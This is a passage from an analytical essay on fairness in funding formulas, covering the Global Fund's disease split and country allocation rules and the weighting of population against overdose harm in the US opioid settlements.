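The Global Fund has to divide its money between the three diseases before it compares countries, because no single measure captures the burden of all three. An independent evaluation for the fund accepted this reasoning but recommended a larger share for tuberculosis. In 2022, tuberculosis killed 1.2 million people in countries the fund supports, more than either of the other diseases. Malaria killed 608,000 worldwide. But the current funding round provides about $1,700 for each of those tuberculosis deaths and $5,600 for each malaria death.

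The board agreed to move towards a split of 40% for HIV, 25% for tuberculosis and 35% for malaria, but only if it had more than $12 billion to give out. It would reach that split at $17 billion. Between those amounts, $40 million of every extra $100 million would go to tuberculosis and $17 million to HIV. One principle behind the plan was to avoid harming existing programmes, many of which keep people alive with daily drugs.

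Country allocations then fell by 17.9% from the previous round, according to the Global Fund (2026), so the old split stayed. If the new split had applied to the $10.783 billion, tuberculosis would have gained about $690 million and HIV would have lost just over $1 billion. The board had accepted the evaluation's argument from burden as a reason to direct new money, but not as a reason to take money from anyone. In Moulin's terms, the existing programmes had something like a prior right.

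Past allocations matter again at a later stage, when the formula can move up to 7.5% of the total to soften sudden cuts. It also sets a floor of $500,000 for each disease programme and a ceiling of 10% of the money for that disease. A country with a quarter of the income-weighted malaria burden would hit the ceiling, so its fair-share ratio by that benchmark could be no more than 0.40 at that stage. The stated reason for the ceiling is to avoid concentrating the money in a few countries, which is a claim on behalf of countries rather than patients. Staff can then adjust the results for gaps in treatment, poor performance and other matters the formula leaves out. In this round they used 1% of the total to limit cuts to malaria programmes in lower-income countries.

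The fund also changed the income weights to favour the poorest countries, and low-income countries had some of the smallest cuts. India, Guatemala and South Africa had deeper cuts. South Africa, which has more people living with HIV than any other country, was allocated up to $403 million for HIV, tuberculosis and its health system. In its allocation letter, the Global Fund (2026) gives disease burden and income level as the main basis for the amount. Djoko Kamgain (2026) argues that the fairness of the new allocations will depend on whether countries can protect services for the most vulnerable as donors withdraw. Weighting by national income is weak on this point because it assumes that a government that can pay for treatment will do so, and patients whose government doesn't pay are no better off for living in a richer country.

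### Population and harm in the opioid settlements

When drug companies agreed to pay for their part in the opioid crisis, American states negotiated a formula for dividing the money. The formula combined each state's population with its overdose deaths, the number of people there with opioid addiction and the quantity of opioids that had reached the state.

West Virginia, which had the highest overdose death rate in the country, objected that the formula gave too much weight to population and too little to the severity of the crisis. The state raised this objection in the bankruptcy of Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, but the judge approved the company's plan anyway in 2021.

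A state with 0.5% of the country's people and 1.5% of its overdose deaths would get $5 million of a $1 billion fund divided by population, and $15 million if the fund were divided by deaths. Each 10 percentage points of weight moved from population to deaths would give it another $1 million. A large state with an average death rate would gain or lose almost nothing, and one with a low death rate would lose money. The states were therefore competing over the weights, and the main justification for the result was that most of them had agreed to it.

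Agreement is a reasonable basis for a settlement, since states that reject a formula can delay the money for everyone. It is weaker evidence that the weights are fair, because small states with severe epidemics have few votes. West Virginia's case is strongest if the money is compensation, since the harm was greatest there. Its case is also good if the money is for treatment, though the number of people living with addiction is then a better measure than the number of deaths. Population is easiest to justify as a benchmark if the money is for prevention, because anyone might become addicted, but even that depends on the risk being similar everywhere.
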